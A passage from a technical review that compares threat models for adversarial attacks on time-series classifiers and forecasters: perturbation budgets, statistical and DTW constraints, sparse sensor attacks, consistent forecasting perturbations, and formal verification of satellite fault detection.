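| Gestures | PGD | 76.2% | 17.75 | 6.05 |
| Gestures | SFAttack | 75.4% | 13.61 | 2.86 |
| Speech sounds | FGSM | 84.6% | 5.31 | 1.38 |
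| Speech sounds | PGD | 87.1% | 5.70 | 1.32 |
| Speech sounds | SFAttack | 89.5% | 4.74 | 0.62 |

SFAttack succeeded about as often as PGD, but its changes to the data were smaller and had less than half as much of the slowly varying component. The L2 sizes of the changes are far above the stated budget of 0.25 for every attack, so they may be totals over many series. We can use them to rank the attacks, but they probably don't describe the change to a single series.

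Gu and colleagues also offer a proof that a one-step attack with proportional changes contains less slow oscillation than an FGSM attack of the same L2 size. Their measurements don't consistently support this. On InceptionTime, the slow part of the proportional attack was larger than FGSM's for heart signals (5.67) and gestures (5.39), although its total L2 size was smaller. A smooth slope can produce a slow perturbation, as can a run of equal signs.

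They assumed, without testing it on people, that slow changes are easier to notice than fast ones. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, believe the opposite. They describe the fast, chaotic noise of standard attacks as easy to detect and prefer smoother changes that follow the trend, also without testing this on people. Both could be right about different signals. A fast ripple stands out on a smooth temperature curve but disappears in engine noise, and a slow shift in a heart recording can be mistaken for normal baseline drift.

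Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* that standard attacks leave physiologically implausible square-wave artefacts in heart signals. When they smoothed the perturbations, medical experts couldn't see them, and the altered recordings still fooled a network that detects irregular rhythms. Removing the steps therefore helps an attacker here, and it doesn't require deleting the slow part.

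### From stored numbers to a working sensor

An attacker who controls the software between the sensor and the model can set each reading separately, as FGSM and PGD assume. One who interferes with the sensor from outside has much less freedom. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kurniawan, Putra and colleagues, 2026) lists several restrictions: readings must stay within the instrument's range, physical signals are continuous, and the accelerometer and gyroscope readings from one device must agree because both sensors respond to the same movement.

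The same ε can require very different physical movements. To raise the acceleration on one axis by 0.0094 g for a whole 2.56-second window, an attacker would have to move the phone about an extra 30 centimetres. For 0.125 g, the distance would be about 4 metres. If the change instead alternates between plus and minus 0.0094 g at every reading, the phone has to vibrate 25 times a second, but only by a few thousandths of a millimetre. Tilting the phone half a degree would be easier than either, but the gyroscope would record it.

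Kurniawan and colleagues reviewed 127 papers published from 2019 to 2025. Attacks on stored data succeeded 85% to 98% of the time. Attacks tried on real hardware succeeded 70% to 97% of the time, but only against WiFi and radar sensing. In one radar study, inexpensive tags made of engineered materials manipulated the estimated distance with 97% accuracy, the angle with 96% and the speed with 91%. For wearable motion sensors, Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that physical attacks "remain entirely unvalidated".

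This is too broad if it means that nobody has manipulated a motion sensor from outside. The survey searched only for papers from January 2019 onward, and an important experiment is older. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) used sound to disturb 20 models of accelerometer. They could bias the output of 75% of the models and control the output of 65%, and they made a fitness tracker count steps that nobody had taken.

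Faking steps requires only a plausible rhythm, though. An FGSM perturbation for a UCI-HAR window is a separate change to each of hundreds of readings on several axes, and the attacker has to align it with the start of the window. *WALNUT* doesn't demonstrate that much control, so the survey's claim may well hold for gradient-based attacks on activity classifiers.

Some software attacks probably have no physical counterpart. Kurniawan and colleagues mention an attack on radar gesture recognition that changes only the padding, the filler added to bring a short recording up to a fixed length. A person watching the gesture would see nothing unusual, and interference with the radar couldn't change values that the software adds later.

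### Limits on statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, object that an epsilon box can contain series with a different true label. In a dataset of chlorine measurements, they found series from different classes with an L2 distance of 0.3 or less, about the average size of an FGSM change at ε = 0.3. Their method, TSA-STAT, limits the change in summary statistics instead:

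|Sᵢ(x + δ) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every statistic i and every channel

They started with nine statistics and dropped those for which the attack's optimisation didn't converge properly on some activity data. The final versions use the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how much weight lies in the extremes).

PGD can't easily enforce such limits. Clipping returns a window to the epsilon box in one operation, but finding the nearest window with a permitted mean, spread and skewness is not as simple. TSA-STAT therefore penalizes changes in these statistics in its loss and takes up to 5,000 gradient steps.

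The method also replaces x + δ with a polynomial such as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with separate coefficients for each reading. For a single window, addition can produce every example the polynomial can, since any altered window equals the original plus some difference. This contradicts Belkhouja and Doppa's claim that the polynomial produces adversarial examples that addition can't. The polynomial can help when one set of coefficients has to work on many windows, and they measured an improvement over addition in that setting.

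On two activity datasets, TSA-STAT made networks predict the attacker's chosen wrong label at least 70% of the time in most tests, even when the networks had been trained with FGSM or PGD examples. Training on TSA-STAT's own examples raised one network's accuracy on unaltered synthetic series from 90% to 97%, and another's on the chlorine data from 83% to 96%, while training on FGSM, PGD or Carlini–Wagner examples generally lowered accuracy. The gains support the idea that the changes TSA-STAT permits were better suited to the data.

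The chosen statistics still do not reliably ensure that a window represents the same activity, because none of them depends on the order of the readings. Reversing a window changes none of them, so the reversed window passes even if each εᵢ is zero. The reversed acceleration of a person sitting down resembles that of a person standing up, and one of the activity datasets includes such transitions. The root mean square also adds almost no constraint beyond the mean and standard deviation, since its square is the sum of their squares.

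TSA-STAT also comes with a certificate, which Belkhouja and Doppa say guarantees the same prediction for any altered series whose mean is within a computed distance of the original mean. No useful classifier could meet this guarantee as stated, because body acceleration averages about zero both when people walk and when they sit, so the certificate for a walking window would also cover sitting windows. The calculation adds random noise with a shifted mean to the series, so any guarantee can apply only to noise of that kind.

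### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after stretching or compressing them in time. It pairs their readings in order, may pair one reading with several others, and adds up the differences for the best pairing:

DTW(x, z) = the minimum, over all permitted pairings, of the sum of |xᵢ − zⱼ|

The series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) have the same peak one step apart. Their L-infinity distance is 1, the full height of the peak, but their DTW distance is 0. An attack limited by DTW distance may therefore shift or stretch a movement in time, which a realistic L-infinity epsilon would not allow.

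In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) used random pairings to create varied adversarial examples efficiently. These examples fooled networks on several real-world datasets, and training on the examples made the networks more robust.

A change can be small by one distance measure and large by another. In the heart-signal tests by Gu and colleagues, PGD's changes to InceptionTime's inputs had a smaller L2 size than FGSM's but a larger DTW distance (217 versus 205). A paper that reports only a DTW budget is therefore hard to compare with one that reports an L2 or L-infinity budget.

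The standard dynamic time warping (DTW) calculation fills a table of 16,384 entries to compare two channels of 128 readings each. The best pairing of readings can switch abruptly as the attack changes the signal, which makes the search harder. The analyst also has to decide how far DTW may stretch time. With no limit, DTW treats an irregular heart rhythm as nearly identical to a regular one, even though the interval between beats can determine the diagnosis.

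Because DTW adds up the differences, it also lets an attacker concentrate them in a few readings. Changing each of 128 readings by 0.0094 g gives a DTW distance of at most 1.2 g, so a 1.2 g limit would allow it. The same limit would also allow a 1.2 g change to a single reading. A DTW limit may therefore need an epsilon limit alongside it.

### A cap on the number of altered sensors

An attacker may be able to reach only some of the sensors. A sparse sensor attack limits how many:

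the number of sensors with any nonzero change ≤ k, and every change ≤ ε

The best unit to count is usually a device or a cable, not a channel, because an attacker who controls an accelerometer's connection controls all three of its axes. The WiFi experiment altered one of three antennas (k = 1) and nearly halved the network's accuracy, so limiting an attacker to one sensor doesn't make a system safe.

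A worst-case test has to find the most damaging set of sensors. With three antennas and k = 1, that takes three attacks. With 50 sensors and k = 3, there are 19,600 sets, and each needs its own PGD run for every input. Attackers can take shortcuts, such as keeping the sensors with the largest gradients, but these may miss sensors that do harm only in combination.

Su and colleagues describe an existing shortcut of this kind for time steps. It computes a change for the whole window, scores each step by masking it, and keeps the change only at the highest-scoring steps. It has the same weakness, because scoring steps one at a time can miss two steps that matter only together.

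The data can't justify a value of k, so an engineer also has to work out which sensors share a cable, a radio link or a supplier. If five sensors send their readings through one gateway, an attacker who takes over the gateway controls all five, so k = 1 is the right limit only if the gateway counts as one sensor.

### One change for each moment

A forecaster that runs at every time step on the last 96 readings uses most readings 96 times. Ordinary attacks treat these windows as unrelated, so the same reading may go up in one and down in the next. Su and colleagues require a single change, pₜ, to the reading vₜ at each time t:

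the perturbation at time t equals pₜ in every window that contains t, and |pₜ| ≤ ε|vₜ|

They used ε = 0.1, so no reading could change by more than 10%. Their attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading before it decides which way to move that reading. It takes ten steps of ε/10 and uses momentum. To make older attacks obey the rule, they ran them on each window separately and then picked one of the conflicting changes to each reading at random. These are the increases in mean squared error for TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road traffic data:

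| Attack | Each window changed separately | One change for each reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| The attack by Su and colleagues | – | 15.5% |

The consistency rule removed nearly all of FGSM's effect, and an attack designed for the rule recovered only part of it. Experiments that attack every window separately can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker could do by altering the historical record once. PGD probably did worse than FGSM because ten steps of ε/10 are too short to cross the box from a random start.

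The same attack was the strongest on all three datasets when every attack had to obey the rule. Averaged over four forecasters, it raised the error by 10.9% on electricity transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on traffic. The best competing attack raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%.

Consistency alone doesn't make an attack physically possible. This method chooses the change to each reading using later windows and the true values they forecast, which extend up to 191 readings into the future. An attacker altering a live sensor wouldn't have those values. The consistency rule is also too strict for an attacker who controls the software just before the model, because that person can change the same stored reading differently each time the model uses it.

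The percentage limit creates a problem because the change it allows depends on where the scale has its zero. A 10% limit lets a temperature of 10 °C change by 1 °C, but if the same temperature is recorded as 50 °F, it can change by 5 °F, or 2.8 °C. On a body acceleration channel, which repeatedly crosses zero, the attacker could hardly change the readings near zero. The consistency rule works just as well with a fixed limit in g.

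Su and colleagues leave classifiers to future work, but the idea would be easy to apply to UCI-HAR. Neighbouring windows share half their readings, so the attacker would choose 576 new numbers for each new window instead of 1,152.

### Noise, drift and scaling chosen by experts

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, tested software that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn it. They discussed with domain experts what could go wrong with the measurements and settled on four kinds of disturbance, each with its own ε:

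- **Noise:** add random values, multiplied by ε and by the signal's amplitude. The values follow a Gaussian, uniform or Poisson distribution.
- **Drift:** add a straight line with slope ε, as a degrading sensor might.
- **Scaling:** change the size of the whole signal by the percentage ε.
- **Missing data:** delete a share ε of the readings at random.

The software first turns measurements of spin rate and friction into histograms. Two networks, each with one hidden layer of ten neurons, then recognise two types of fault and assign each fault one of three urgency levels. A verifier could handle the networks but not the preprocessing.

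Longuet and colleagues disturbed each recording ten times, computed a histogram each time, and used the lowest and highest value of every bar to define an envelope of possible histograms. A verifier called Marabou then either proved that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the envelope or found a histogram for which the answer changes. In one case, Gaussian noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude was enough for Marabou to find a histogram that moved a fault from the lowest urgency level to the middle one.

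At similar signal-to-noise ratios, the networks tolerated uniform noise much better than Gaussian or Poisson noise. Drift had little effect, and for most fault classes neither did missing data, even when half the readings were gone. Scaling by more than 2% often changed the urgency level, though the networks were still far better at recognising that a fault was present. An engineer can use this result directly by checking whether the wheel's calibration stays within 2%.

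A proof about the envelope isn't a proof about the raw signal, because an envelope built from ten samples can miss histograms that the disturbance could produce and also contains some that it couldn't. Using 100 samples widened the envelope by only about 2% and took roughly nine times as much computation. Even with more samples, random noise wouldn't represent the worst case, because an attacker would choose the most harmful pattern.

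Each disturbance also has its own scale, so a drift of 0.01 and a scaling of 0.01 aren't comparable. The study converts most of them to a signal-to-noise ratio, but can't do this for missing data. It tests the disturbances one at a time, whereas an ageing sensor might have noise, drift and a scaling error together.

### A box sized by sensor error

The epsilon box can contain all realistic signals, even though it doesn't describe them. If a sensor's error never exceeds 0.024 g on any reading, the recorded window lies within a box of that size around the true window, whatever pattern the errors form. A verifier's proof for the box then covers any combination of noise, offset and drift, without a model of how the errors depend on one another. Surviving a strong PGD attack is weaker evidence, but it also applies to every combination.

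The data sheet for the BMI270 motion sensor gives rough sizes for such a box. The sensor's typical acceleration offset of 0.020 g plus five times its noise is 0.024 g, which is an ε of 0.079 for a z-scored channel with a standard deviation of 0.3 g. For rotation, the same sum is 0.72 degrees per second, or an ε of 0.024 with a standard deviation of 30 degrees per second. The image budget of 0.031 would be too small for the acceleration channel and larger than necessary for the rotation channel. These offsets are typical values, so a safety case should use the sensor's largest possible error instead.

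This size also answers much of the objection that the box may contain windows with another label. If two activities produce readings that differ by less than the sensor's error, no classifier can reliably use those readings to tell them apart.

A failure inside the box is harder to interpret, because no sensor or attacker may be able to produce the perturbation. An analyst can apply the narrower limits by repeating the attack with consistent windows, or with only one device under attack, to see whether it still succeeds. If it succeeds only when every reading changes independently, the model is vulnerable to someone who controls the software but perhaps not to a faulty sensor.

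Some ordinary faults change individual readings by more than the limit allows and need separate tests. A 2% scaling error changes a reading of 1 g by 0.020 g, which is within a limit of 0.024 g, but it changes a reading of 2 g by 0.040 g, which exceeds it. Missing readings and timing errors can change individual values by far more.
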